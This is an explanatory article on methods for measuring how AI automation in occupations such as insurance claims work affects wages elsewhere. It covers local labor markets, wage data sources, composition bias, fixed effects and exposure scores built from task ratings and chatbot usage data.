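# Measuring how AI automation in some jobs affects wages in other jobs and in local communities

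## How automation in one job changes wages in others

Automation in one occupation can change pay in occupations that have not been automated, an effect economists call a spillover. Spillovers can lower pay, as when office clerks who lose their jobs compete for work at a hospital's front desk. They can also raise pay, as when automation makes a product cheaper and customers spend the savings on something else. Most methods for measuring spillovers come from earlier research on how industrial robots and the growth of imports from China affected the labor market. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have begun to use similar methods to study generative AI, software that produces text, code and images on request.

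### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Much of this research treats a job as a bundle of tasks, each of which a person or a machine could do. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, use the example of a smartphone, which requires design, chipmaking, assembly, quality control, accounting and sales. Craft workers, low-skill workers or robots could do the assembly. Automation moves a task from people to machines, and it rarely takes every task in an occupation at once.

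Insurance claims are a good example. An adjuster investigates a claim, decides whether the policy covers the loss, watches for fraud, talks to lawyers and negotiates a settlement, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators*. Software can already estimate the payout from photographs of a damaged house, but negotiating with an owner who disputes the estimate is harder to automate. The clerks who process the paperwork are more exposed to automation. Their tasks include checking forms for completeness, calculating claim amounts and typing data into records, according to *Insurance Claims and Policy Processing Clerks* in O*NET OnLine, a public database of occupations. One insurer, Lemonade, says automation handled about 55% of its claims, TechSpot reports.

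Even within an automated occupation, whether pay rises or falls depends on which tasks are automated, so the number of tasks lost is not enough to predict it. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that when machines take an occupation's simple tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, fewer people qualify for it, and pay rises. When machines take the difficult tasks, more people can do the remaining work and pay falls. Bookkeepers and accounting clerks fit the first pattern. Between 1980 and 2018, their employment fell by a third while their real hourly wages rose by nearly 40%, according to MIT Sloan.

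### The displacement and productivity effects

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, start from an identity:

wage bill = value added × labor share

The wage bill, which is everything employers pay their workers, equals value added times the labor share. Value added is what a business earns from its sales after paying its suppliers, and the labor share is the fraction of value added that goes to workers. Automation affects both. It lowers the labor share by reducing demand for workers whose tasks machines take over, which is called the displacement effect. But it also cuts costs and raises output, and the extra output requires more of the tasks that people still do, which is called the productivity effect.

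In a hypothetical city of 100,000 workers, insurers employ 4,000 people to handle claims at $75,000 each, for a total wage bill of $300 million. If value added is $500 million, the labor share is 60%. The insurers then automate a quarter of this work with software. If nothing else changed, the wage bill would fall to $225 million and the labor share to 45%.

The software costs $50 million a year, compared with $75 million for the workers it replaces. If the $25 million saving becomes extra value added, value added rises by 5% to $525 million. The wage bill is then 45% of that, or about $236 million. This productivity effect offsets about $11 million of the $75 million in wages lost to displacement. For workers as a group to break even, value added would have to rise by a third.

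If the software instead costs $70 million, it displaces the same number of people but saves only $5 million, and the wage bill drops to about $227 million. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies" and consider them a bigger threat to wages than highly productive ones. Their example is automated customer service, which replaced human agents but didn't work very well.

New kinds of work can also offset displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. They estimate that from 1947 to 1987 it raised US labor demand by 0.47% a year, while displacement lowered it by 0.48%. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to 0.7% a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35%. They infer these figures from changes in each industry's labor share that wages and capital costs cannot explain. Because they assume competitive markets, their method would count a fall in labor share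 caused by firms gaining market power as automation.

The identity also does not show how much of a fall in the wage bill comes from lost jobs and how much from lower pay. In the invented city, a wage bill of $225 million could mean that 3,000 people earn the old salary, or that all 4,000 earn three-quarters of it.

### Five ways the effect reaches other workers

If 1,000 of the 4,000 claims jobs disappear, the city loses 1% of its jobs, but pay may also change for people in the other 99%.

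**Competition for other jobs.** The former claims workers look for work that uses similar skills, such as hospital billing or back-office work at a bank. With more applicants for the same vacancies, pay falls. If all 1,000 move into a group of occupations that employs 20,000 people, the supply of workers there grows by 5%. If employers hire 2% more people for every 1% that pay falls, pay has to fall by 2.5% before everyone has a job. The workers already in those occupations lose, even though their own tasks haven't been automated, and they may in turn compete for jobs elsewhere, which economists call ripple effects. Their employers pay less for staff and may expand, so the same spillover can lower wages and raise employment. Lower wages also make further automation less worthwhile, an effect that *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) includes in its model of firms' decisions to automate.

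The speed depends mostly on how the insurers cut jobs. Mass layoffs would put 1,000 people on the job market within months. Ergo, a German insurer owned by Munich Re, is instead cutting 1,000 positions in telephony and claims processing over five years, with no forced redundancies, according to Claims Journal's *Munich Re Unit to Cut 1,000 Positions as AI Takes Over Jobs* (2026).

**Weaker outside options.** A billing clerk who could leave for a well-paid claims job is in a strong position to ask for a raise. Once the insurers stop hiring, the clerk's outside option, the best job available elsewhere, gets worse. This weakens the clerk's bargaining position, even if the clerk never competes with a displaced claims worker.

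Beaudry, Green and Sand (2012), in *Does Industrial Composition Matter for Wages?*, measured how losing high-paying jobs affects wages in a city's other jobs, using data on US cities from 1970 to 2007. Their example is a city that loses an industry employing 10% of its workers at wages 20% above the city's average, roughly as Pittsburgh did with steel in the 1980s. If those workers move to ordinary jobs and nobody else's pay changes, the city's average wage falls by 10% × 20%, or 2%. They estimate that it actually falls by 6–7%.

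The extra comes from feedback. In their model, the wage in each industry depends partly on the average wage in the city, because that average is what a worker can expect to find elsewhere. Call the strength of this dependence γ, a number between 0 and 1. If the loss of good jobs lowers the average by an amount C, wages in every industry fall by γ × C, which lowers the average again, and so on. Holding employment fixed, the rounds add up to:

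total fall in the average wage = C / (1 − γ)

With C at 2% and γ at two-thirds, the total is 6%. In the invented city, if the lost claims jobs paid 20% more than similar workers earn elsewhere, the accounting loss is 1% × 20%, or 0.2% of the average wage, and the full loss might be 0.6–0.7%. The full-loss figure assumes that a result about whole industries also holds for a single occupation. The estimates also describe changes over ten years, so we can infer little from them about the first two. And the model lets people look for work only while unemployed, which Beaudry and colleagues call an important limitation.

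This channel is the main reason wages can fall without layoffs. Workers' outside options get worse when employers stop filling vacancies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 389,700 claims adjusters and related workers in the United States and projects about 21,600 openings a year, all to replace people who leave. If insurers filled none of these openings, the occupation would shrink by more than 5% a year without layoffs, and people who had hoped to move into those jobs would have less bargaining power.

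*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares US occupations by exposure, a score for how much of their work AI could do or speed up. By 2025, median wages in a high-exposure occupation (90th percentile) had fallen 4.9% relative to a low-exposure one (10th percentile), with no detectable change in employment. Workers in the more exposed occupations also changed jobs less often. The relative fall in starting pay was larger, at 10.8% by 2026, which makes sense because employers can lower the next offer at once but seldom cut the salaries of existing staff. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) concludes from its own data that the adjustment so far has been mainly in employment and much less in base pay. Both results concern workers in exposed occupations, so neither measures a spillover to other workers.

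Automation in one job can lower wages in others by reducing local spending. If the 1,000 claims workers find new jobs at $55,000, their combined income is $20 million a year lower. They used to spend part of that money on restaurant meals, haircuts and home repair, which economists call non-tradable services because people buy them where they are produced. Demand for waiters, barbers and builders falls, and so do their pay or hours. This can begin within weeks of a layoff, though savings and severance pay delay it. Acemoglu and Restrepo found this pattern after industrial robots arrived, with losses in local construction, retail and personal services.

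**Cheaper insurance and higher profits.** Competition may force the insurers to pass on the $25 million they save as lower premiums, or shareholders may keep it. Either way, policyholders or shareholders have more to spend, and the people who supply what they buy can earn more. This is the productivity effect beyond the insurance industry, and it is why a spillover can be positive. But if only 4% of the policyholders and shareholders live in the city, only $1 million of the gain arrives there. The rest is spread so thinly across the country that it is almost impossible to see in any one place. The gain is also likely to arrive slowly, since premiums change only when policies renew and insurers may keep the savings until a rival undercuts them.

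Effects spread thinly across many industries can still be large in total. Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, followed 28 industries in 19 developed countries over four decades. Rising productivity cut employment in the industries where it occurred, but job gains in customer industries and from higher overall demand more than offset those losses. The labor share, however, fell in the innovating industries, and gains elsewhere did not offset the fall. Their productivity measure covers every source of improvement, from robots to better management, so the results cannot show whether AI will have the same effects.

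**Migration.** Some people leave the city, and others who would have come for an insurance job go elsewhere. With fewer people competing for work, wages in the city recover somewhat, but the extra workers can push down wages in the places that receive them. Moving is expensive and most people put it off, so these effects take years. Migration can also worsen the city's loss of local spending, because a smaller population needs fewer barbers.

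### Direct, relative and aggregate effects

The direct effect of automation is the change in pay or employment among workers whose own tasks a machine took over, here the claims staff. A spillover is the change that the same automation causes among everyone else. The aggregate effect is the total of both across the whole economy.

Most studies compare more affected places or occupations with less affected ones, which yields a relative effect rather than any of these. The relative effect can differ greatly from the aggregate one. Suppose wages fall by 3% in cities with many insurers and rise by 1% in all other cities because insurance becomes cheaper. The relative effect is −4%. If the insurance cities hold a fifth of all workers, the aggregate effect is 0.2 × (−3%) + 0.8 × 1%, or +0.2%. A researcher who mistook the relative effect for the aggregate one would report that wages had fallen by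 4% when the average wage had risen slightly.

A comparison between cities can also understate automation's effect on wages. If automation lowered wages by 2% in every city, the comparison would show no effect.

Automation's effect on one industry or area can differ from its effect on the whole economy. Autor and Salomons found that when an industry's productivity grew one percentage point a year faster than another's, its employment tended to grow almost one point slower. Yet total employment grew in every country they studied between 1970 and 2007. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered wages in the affected area by 0.77% relative to areas with no exposure. After allowing for cheaper goods and shared profits across the country, the estimated fall was 0.42%. This second estimate deserves less confidence because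 it depends on a model of how places trade with one another, while the first comes fairly directly from data.

### The city without AI

Researchers can't observe what wages in a city would have been without automation, so they have to estimate it. In US claims adjusting, for example, industry employment fell by about 21% in the year to May 2026, but Insurance Business' *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI* lists cost pressures, changing claims volumes and a general hiring slowdown as other possible contributors. High interest rates are another possible cause, but the case for them is weak. Insurance Business' *Insurance keeps losing jobs. AI is only part of the story* reports that finance and insurance employment grew while rates were rising and fell most sharply after they had started to come down. Each of these arguments depends on a guess about what would have happened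 anyway. Every method of measuring spillovers uses a stand-in for the city without AI, which can be another city, another occupation, the same city a few years earlier or a mathematical model. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the stand-in matches what would have happened without AI.

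## Choosing the labor market, the wage data and the comparison group

To measure how the lost claims jobs affected other people's pay, a researcher has to choose the boundaries of the labor market, the wage data and a comparison group. A poor choice of any of these can hide a spillover or make one appear where there is none.

### Where the market ends

A labor market here means the jobs that the affected workers could realistically take. If the researcher defines it too narrowly, displaced workers take jobs outside it and lower pay there, which the study misses. Too broad a definition makes a large local effect hard to see, because most of the people included in the average are unaffected.

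Most studies of robots and Chinese imports use the commuting zone, a group of US counties within which most people both live and work, as the local labor market. These zones cover the whole country, including rural areas. But using them means treating everyone in a place as part of one market, even though a surgeon may look for jobs nationwide and a cashier only within a short bus ride.

The government publishes wages by occupation for metropolitan areas, but these areas leave out rural counties, and their boundaries change. When the main US survey of occupational wages adopted new boundaries in 2015, the number of metropolitan areas rose from 380 to 394. Even if an area kept its name, its figures from before and after the change may not be comparable, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions*.

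Treating an occupation as a national market makes sense for people who would move or work remotely to stay in their line of work. But it misses the claims workers who switch to hospital billing, and much of the spillover happens through such switches. Researchers can check how much this matters by repeating the analysis with broader groups of occupations, so that people who switch to a similar job stay in the same market. Azar and colleagues did this in their study of US occupations and got similar results, which suggests that moves between closely related jobs don't distort their estimate much.

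Defining a labor market as one occupation in one city comes closest to how most people look for work, but the groups are small. Azar and colleagues split each occupation by both city and employer, which gives them about 1.7 million groups. Many of these groups hired nobody in some years, so only about 14% of the observations belong to groups with a starting wage in every year.

Remote work widens the labor market for some occupations but hardly affects others, such as barbers and waiters, for whom the city remains the right market. In the hypothetical city, 1,000 displaced claims workers moved into occupations employing 20,000 people, and pay there fell by 2.5%. If those jobs are remote and the market spans ten such cities, the same 1,000 people add only 0.5% to a workforce of 200,000, and pay falls by 0.25% in all ten. A comparison of the first city with the other nine would find no effect,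 although the total loss in wages is the same.

Remote workers may also live far from the place where their jobs are counted. The government's occupational survey counts employees at their permanent duty station, while household surveys count them at home. If an insurance adjuster working from a small town loses a job with a city insurer, the job loss may appear in the city's figures and the resulting drop in restaurant spending in the town's.

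These problems are worst in the occupations that matter most for AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found only two occupations suited to remote work among the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI. Comparing places is also difficult because office and clerical jobs are highly exposed but, as Brookings points out, not especially concentrated in particular local markets. That may help displaced clerks find other work nearby, but it gives researchers smaller differences in exposure between cities to study.

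### Wages that change at different speeds

Employers can change advertised pay at any time, and starting pay changes with the next hire. But they seldom cut the salaries of current staff, so average pay can take years to reflect a fall in starting pay.

Suppose starting pay falls by 10%, employers replace 15% of their staff each year and no existing employee takes a pay cut. Average pay is then 1.5% lower after one year, 2.8% lower after two and 3.9% lower after three. Starting pay is therefore the better early signal of spillovers that work through workers' weaker outside options.

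Advertised pay is even faster, but many advertisements don't list pay, and the mix of those that do can change for reasons unrelated to AI. Laws requiring employers to list pay took effect in New York City in November 2022 and in California and Washington State in January 2023, within about a month of ChatGPT's release. Advertisements that list pay may therefore come from different kinds of employers before and after the release. AI may also affect the advertisements directly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that it leads employers to post more jobs they don't really intend to fill.

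Total earnings include overtime, bonuses and commissions, which employers can cut well before they cut base pay. A study that measures only base pay would miss those cuts. Total earnings also depend on hours, so a waiter who loses a shift earns less at the same hourly wage. For a study of local spending, that lost income matters as much as a pay cut.

### The main sources

No US source is at once fast, complete and detailed about occupations.

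| Source | Coverage | Pay measured | Typical delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) | About 830 occupations in about 530 areas | Regular pay, without overtime | About a year | Pools three years of surveys |
| Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) | More than 95% of US jobs, by county and industry | Total pay, including bonuses and severance | About five months | No occupations |
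| American Community Survey (ACS) | About 3.5 million addresses a year | Earnings over the past 12 months, as people report them | Nine months or more after the year ends | Blurred timing |
| ADP payrolls | 3.5–5 million employees in the Stanford sample | Base pay | About two months | Mostly larger firms |
| Revelio | Online profiles of about 148 million US workers | Advertised pay and partly imputed starting pay | About two months | Much of the pay is an estimate |

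**OEWS** is the obvious source for comparing occupations, but it responds slowly to sudden changes because each set of estimates combines six surveys of employers. The May 2025 estimates use surveys from November 2022 to May 2025, and the oldest covers pay in the period that included November 12, 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In the May 2023 estimates, five of the six surveys predate ChatGPT.

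The Bureau of Labor Statistics updates the older wages to the current date with one factor for each of 22 broad occupation groups. The factor is the same in every area, according to the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics May 2025 Survey Methods*. Suppose clerks' pay falls by 6% in one city just after the May 2024 survey and nowhere else. Only the last two of the six surveys include the lower pay, and the national factor for office workers barely changes. If the surveys have equal weight, the city's May 2025 estimate shows a fall of about 2%.

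The survey also has large gaps. Its estimates represent 8.8 million employers' sites, of which about 704,000 responded. For most of the rest, the Bureau of Labor Statistics models wages from about ten similar sites, which can be in another city or state. It adjusts for differences in pay between the two places, but the adjustment uses three years of data, so a recent fall in pay in one place has little effect on it. The modeling can therefore make a wage cut in one city look smaller than it was and lower the wage estimates for another city. The Bureau does not encourage people to use the survey to track changes over time.

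Pooling also makes one result hard to interpret. Azar and colleagues used this survey to estimate a relative fall in wages of 6.7% for 2024 and 4.9% for 2025. If AI had caused a lasting fall, the estimate should have grown, because the share of surveys taken after ChatGPT's release rose from half to five-sixths. The difference may be chance, and the updating factors may have made some of the fall appear earlier, so I put little weight on the exact timing.

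The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) is based on employers' unemployment insurance reports, so it is close to a full count of jobs. It reports wages by industry, not occupation, so it cannot be used to separate the wages of claims clerks from those of insurance executives. It is much better suited to measuring spillovers into restaurants, barbershops and construction, because those are industries.

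In most states, the pay figures include bonuses, stock options and severance, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *QCEW Overview*, so average pay can rise even when salaries do not. If the city's insurers dismissed 1,000 of their 4,000 claims workers at the start of a quarter and gave each a lump sum worth three months' salary, total pay that quarter would stay at $75 million, but only 3,000 people would remain on the payroll. Average weekly pay would rise by a third, from $1,442 to $1,923, entirely because of the layoffs. Bonuses can also distort the average. In the year to the first quarter of 2026, average weekly pay rose by 7.9% in New York County (Manhattan) and by 11.1% in its financial sector, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports. Wall Street firms pay many of their bonuses in that quarter, so these increases are a poor guide to changes in a bank clerk's salary.

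The American Community Survey (ACS) records occupation, age, education and place of residence together, which makes it useful for studying who loses from automation. But respondents answer throughout the year and report their earnings over the previous 12 months, so the 2023 survey mixes pay from 2022 and 2023 about equally. The survey is also safer for wages than for job counts. The Census Bureau revised its migration estimates for the 2024 survey and advises users to compare averages and percentages instead of totals where possible. The monthly Current Population Survey provides data sooner, but its sample is too small for narrow groups of workers.

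**ADP** runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. Its records are available quickly and come from actual paychecks, and researchers can follow a worker from month to month within a firm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a sample of firms that stayed with ADP throughout the period, which excludes new and failed businesses. Job titles are missing for about 30% of the sample, and the researchers fill in some of them from the same worker's other records. Retail, hotels and restaurants are underrepresented, which is a serious drawback for measuring lost local spending.

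**Revelio** is a company that assembles work histories from online profiles. These rarely list pay, so it estimates starting pay from job advertisements, salary websites, visa applications and a government survey, using details such as the employer, job title and location. Azar and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between these wages and those in the OEWS. This is reassuring about pay levels, because occupations that pay well in one source mostly pay well in the other. It is much weaker evidence that the estimates would correctly track a 3% fall over two years. The advertised wages in the same data are not estimates, so they are a useful check.

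Denmark's registers avoid many of these problems. Employers report each employee's pay and hours every month, and Statistics Denmark can link the reports to occupation, education, age and home address for the whole population. A researcher can follow a claims worker who leaves insurance, becomes unemployed and then takes a hospital job in another town, and can also see how pay changed for the clerks already working at the hospital. Economists have linked these records to surveys of AI use. However, Denmark is small, so an occupation within a town may contain only a few people. Collective agreements also cover most workers, so wages there may respond to AI differently from wages in the United States.

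### When the average rises but nobody gets a raise

Suppose five workers earn $20 an hour and five earn $40, for an average of $30. Two of the $20 workers lose their jobs. The average among the remaining eight is $32.50, an increase of 8.3%, though nobody got a raise. The average rose only because the group changed, which economists call composition bias.

The bias can reverse the sign of an effect. If the eight remaining workers also take a 5% pay cut, their average wage is still $30.88, 2.9% above the average before the layoffs.

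In the occupations that receive displaced workers, the bias is usually in the opposite direction. Suppose a hospital has ten billing clerks on $25 an hour and hires two former claims workers at $20. The clerks' average wage falls by 3.3% to $24.17, which looks like a negative spillover even though the original clerks earn the same as before.

Researchers often correct for this by dividing workers into demographic cells, such as women aged 25 to 34 with a college degree, and tracking average pay within each cell. They then average across the cells, weighting each by its share of workers before AI arrived. If the $20 workers are all young and the $40 workers are all older, pay hasn't changed in either cell and the adjusted average stays at $30. But this method can't adjust for traits the data don't record, such as skill. If employers dismiss the least skilled people within each cell, average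 pay in the cell still rises.

A better fix is to follow the same people over time, which requires data like Denmark's registers or, within a firm, ADP's payrolls. The result still depends on which people the researcher follows. The eight who kept their jobs had no change in pay. If the other two find work at $15, the average for all ten original workers falls 3.3%, to $29. A study of only those who stay in their jobs leaves out the people who lose most. It also leaves out new hires, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues examine stayers and new hires separately. People who stay usually earn more as they gain experience, so the researcher still has to compare them with similar people in less exposed jobs.

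### Comparing affected workers with other affected workers

Spillovers can also affect the comparison group. Suppose AI lowers pay by 5% in a city's exposed jobs, and competition from displaced workers and weaker local spending then lower pay by 2% in its unexposed jobs. A researcher who uses the unexposed workers to estimate how pay would have changed without AI will find an effect of only 3%.

If 40% of the city's workers are in exposed jobs, the true average loss is:

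0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 2% = 3.2%

The 3% estimate happens to be close to the average, but for the wrong reason. It understates the loss in exposed jobs, and a researcher who took it as the effect on the exposed 40% and assumed no effect on the rest would calculate an average loss of just 1.2%. The general relationship is:

average change = share exposed × gap + change in unexposed jobs

The comparison supplies the gap. It cannot supply the last term, which is the spillover.

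A positive spillover makes the gap too large instead, as when cheaper insurance raised wages in the other cities.

Researchers can estimate the spillover by comparing unexposed workers in this city with people in the same occupations elsewhere, such as barbers in a city with few insurers. If pay there didn't change, the missing 2% shows up in the comparison. The other city has to be similar enough for a fair comparison but separate enough that the same spillover doesn't reach it. Nearby cities are often more alike, but they are also more likely to share commuters, customers and migrants.

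### What fixed effects remove

Many studies add fixed effects, controls that remove everything the members of a group share. A city-by-year fixed effect removes whatever affected all workers in a city in a given year, such as a local recession. It also removes any spillover that the whole city shares.

To see why, suppose exposure itself lowers pay by 3% in exposed jobs, and a spillover then lowers everyone's pay by the same amount. The fixed effect in effect subtracts the city's average change from each group's change:

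| Shared spillover | Exposed jobs | Unexposed jobs | City average | Exposed minus average | Unexposed minus average | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3% | 0% | −1.2% | −1.8% | +1.2% | −3% |
| −2% | −5% | −2% | −3.2% | −1.8% | +1.2% | −3% |
| −4% | −7% | −4% | −5.2% | −1.8% | +1.2% | −3% |

The city's average loss more than quadruples from the top row to the bottom, but the estimate doesn't change. A bigger sample or better wage data wouldn't fix this. If the spillover is uneven and hurts billing clerks more than barbers, the estimate includes some of it, but only as part of the estimated effect of exposure.

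Other fixed effects can also remove part of AI's effect along with unrelated shocks. In their Revelio analysis, Azar and colleagues use city-by-year effects together with firm-by-year effects, which remove a weak year at one company but also any pay change that AI causes across its whole staff. In some checks they add occupation-by-year effects, which remove national shocks to claims adjusters, including any fall in pay that AI causes for all adjusters. The estimates then compare adjusters whose detailed work was more exposed with those whose work was less exposed. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that spillovers may reach low-exposure occupations, and they correctly describe their estimates as differences between occupations.

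To measure a spillover that a whole city shares, a researcher has to leave out the city-by-year effects and compare cities. Without those effects, the estimate also reflects other local events, such as an unrelated factory closure in the same year. The comparison also requires a measure of how exposed each city was to AI.

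## Measuring how exposed jobs and places are to AI

Economists usually measure a city's exposure to AI by giving each occupation an exposure score and averaging the scores across the city's workers. Records of who uses AI are a more direct measure, but they also contain errors, and errors in measuring exposure carry over into the wage estimate.

### Scoring a job by its tasks

Many studies use the scores of Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, which start from 19,265 task descriptions in O*NET. For each task, raters judged whether a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a person needs without lowering the quality. They chose one of three ratings:

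- E0: no.
- E1: yes, with a chatbot alone.
- E2: not with a chatbot alone, but yes with extra software built on top of it.

An occupation's score is an average over its tasks. Tasks that O*NET lists as "core" count twice as much as "supplemental" ones. In the most common version, called beta, an E1 task is worth 1, an E2 task 0.5 and an E0 task nothing. Here is the calculation for an insurance claims clerk, with invented ratings:

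| Task | Weight | Rating | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters to policyholders | 2 | E1 | 2 |
| Check forms for completeness | 2 | E2 | 1 |
| Calculate claim amounts | 2 | E2 | 1 |
| Enter data into records | 2 | E2 | 1 |
| Summarize files for adjusters | 1 | E1 | 1 |
| Sort paper mail | 1 | E0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | | 6 |

The clerk's beta score is 6/10, or 0.6. A stricter version, alpha, excludes E2 tasks and gives 0.3. A looser one, zeta, counts them in full and gives 0.9. Beta gives E2 tasks half weight to reflect the investment needed to build and install the extra software, but the weight is a convention rather than an estimate. Across all occupations, the human ratings average 0.14 for alpha, 0.30 for beta and 0.46 for zeta.

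Eloundou and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 rate the tasks, and the ratings matched about two-thirds of the time. The human raters knew the technology well but not most of the jobs. They mainly rated general activities, often without knowing which occupation each belonged to, so a single activity could cover both a casino cashier handling cash and an online merchant confirming an order. The 50% threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, as Eloundou and colleagues admit, and a task that AI speeds up by 40% counts as unexposed. Barbers came out with fairly high exposure, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use them as the unaffected group in a study of spillovers.

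### Adding data on actual use

Eloundou and colleagues measured what AI could do, while the Anthropic Economic Index tracks what people do with one product, Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Anthropic matches conversations to O*NET tasks and occupations and publishes each one's share of conversations. In one release, business and financial work made up 5.9% of conversations, which doesn't mean that 5.9% of workers in those fields used Claude or that Claude did 5.9% of their work.

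Massenkoff and McCrory combined the two approaches in a measure called observed exposure, which Anthropic published in March 2026. A task counts only if it has a beta rating above zero and people use Claude for it often enough at work. It gets full weight if people hand it over to Claude completely and half weight if Claude only assists them. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each. If clerks spend 40% of their time on tasks that people hand over to Claude, 20% on tasks where Claude assists, and the rest on tasks with too little use to count, their observed exposure is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.5.

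Observed exposure excludes tasks that AI could speed up in theory but that people rarely give it. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude doing it. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could speed up 94% of the work by the beta measure, but observed exposure was only 33%. Computer programmers scored highest, at 75%, while 30% of workers were in occupations that scored zero.

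### Problems with chat logs

A task can account for many chats without many workers using AI for it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, show that the number of chats about a task depends on three things:

chats = amount of the task in the economy × adoption rate × chats per use

Suppose writing reports and checking invoices are equally common, and 20% of the workers who do each task use AI for it. If a report takes six chats and an invoice takes two, report writing will have three times the share of chats that invoice checking has, even though the adoption rates are the same.

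Sorting chats into occupations is also difficult because the software usually has no information about the user's job. When an insurance adjuster asks for help with a letter denying a claim, the software may classify the chat as editing. More than 15% of ChatGPT chats were classified as editing written materials, though only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. The task shares from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot also differ, with correlations below 0.4.

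Chatbot users also differ from the workforce as a whole. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that workers in computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment but produce 32% of consumer conversations with Claude. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but produce 0.7% of conversations.

Yin and Ogut tested how much the choice of chatbot data matters by running the same employment regression with ten exposure scores built from different data. The largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest, and for weekly wages the ratio was 3.7. Replacing data from Claude's consumer app with data from its business customers reversed the sign of the employment estimate. However, the business estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, which weakens the evidence for a reversal.

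Yin and Ogut then reweighted two of the scores to match the mix of occupations in the US workforce. The employment estimate shrank by 42% with Copilot data and by 93% with a version of observed exposure. The most exposed occupations changed too, from statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers.

The reweighting probably overcorrects. Cooks are scarce among Claude's users partly because they have less use for a chatbot, which is information about their exposure, but the reweighting treats their scarcity as a sampling problem. Massenkoff and McCrory count a task only if its use passes a threshold, so a surplus of programmers may distort their measure less than it distorts scores based directly on conversation shares. Still, a wage result deserves little confidence if it holds with only one company's chat data.

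### Do the scores predict who uses AI?

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they include people who don't use AI. Bick and colleagues surveyed about 5,000 US adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones the worker did and which AI helped with. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

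Beta explained 40% of the variation in adoption across occupations, zeta 50%, and alpha less than 5%. This suggests that the half weight beta gives to tasks requiring extra software is now too low, perhaps because much of the software that raters had to imagine in 2023 now exists. An older score that compares the abilities a job requires with those of AI systems explained 53%. The scores are much worse at predicting whether a particular worker uses AI, since even a worker's exact occupation explains less than 18% of the variation in use between workers.

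Some of the largest gaps between predicted and actual AI use are in clerical jobs. Based on their zeta score, 61% of insurance claims and policy processing clerks would be expected to use AI, but only 34% did. For receptionists, the figures were 54% and 8%. Bick and colleagues suggest that rules on confidential data, standardized procedures and limited technical skills hold back AI use in these jobs.

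Low reported AI use among clerks doesn't show that their jobs are safe. If an insurer installs software that processes claims from start to finish, the remaining clerks may never use it and will truthfully report that they don't use AI. The clerks it replaced will no longer be in the sample as clerks. Bick and colleagues also note that respondents may overlook AI built into other programs. Surveys therefore measure the use of AI as a tool better than they measure its replacement of workers, which is what matters for studying spillovers from displaced workers.

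Cost also helps explain the gap between exposure and use. Suppose software can process 40 claims an hour and costs $60 an hour to run, including the time people spend checking its work. That is $1.50 per claim. Now suppose two clerks have the same exposure score and each earn $25 an hour. If one processes 10 claims an hour, each claim costs $2.50, so the software is worth buying to do that clerk's work. If the other processes 20, each claim costs $1.25, which is less than the software would cost.

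In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) built an index of comparative advantage, which compares AI's productivity and cost with workers' productivity and pay. In a representative survey of German employees, the index explained almost 60% of the variation in AI adoption across occupations, compared with 14% for exposure alone. The two measures gave substantially different results for about 30% of workers.

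I would not treat the 60% as evidence of how well the index forecasts adoption, because Lindenlaub and colleagues inferred the cost of using AI partly from who had adopted it, which helps the index fit the same adoption data. The 14% is also well below what Bick and colleagues found for beta in the United States, so exposure scores may be more useful in some countries and years than in others.

### From jobs to places

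To score a place, a researcher multiplies each occupation's score by its share of local jobs and adds up the results:

place exposure = sum of (share of local jobs × occupation's score)

Take a town where 30% of workers are clerks with a score of 0.6, 20% are professionals with a score of 0.5, and 50% do manual or care work with a score of 0.1. Its exposure is:

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.33

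A town where 57.5% of workers are professionals, 42.5% are manual and care workers, and none are clerks also scores 0.33. If AI replaces clerks but makes professionals more productive, wages in the two towns could move in opposite directions. Reporting clerical and professional exposure separately would show the difference.

The job shares should come from before AI arrived. If half the clerks in the first town lose their jobs to AI and move away, clerks fall from 30% to 18% of the workforce, and the town's score falls from 0.33 to 0.28. A study using the new shares would classify the town as less exposed because AI had displaced its clerks. Hiring Lab weights its scores for metropolitan areas by the mix of job advertisements over the past 12 months. Those scores are useful for describing today's openings but poorly suited to measuring AI's effects, since employers may cut advertisements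 for exposed jobs first.

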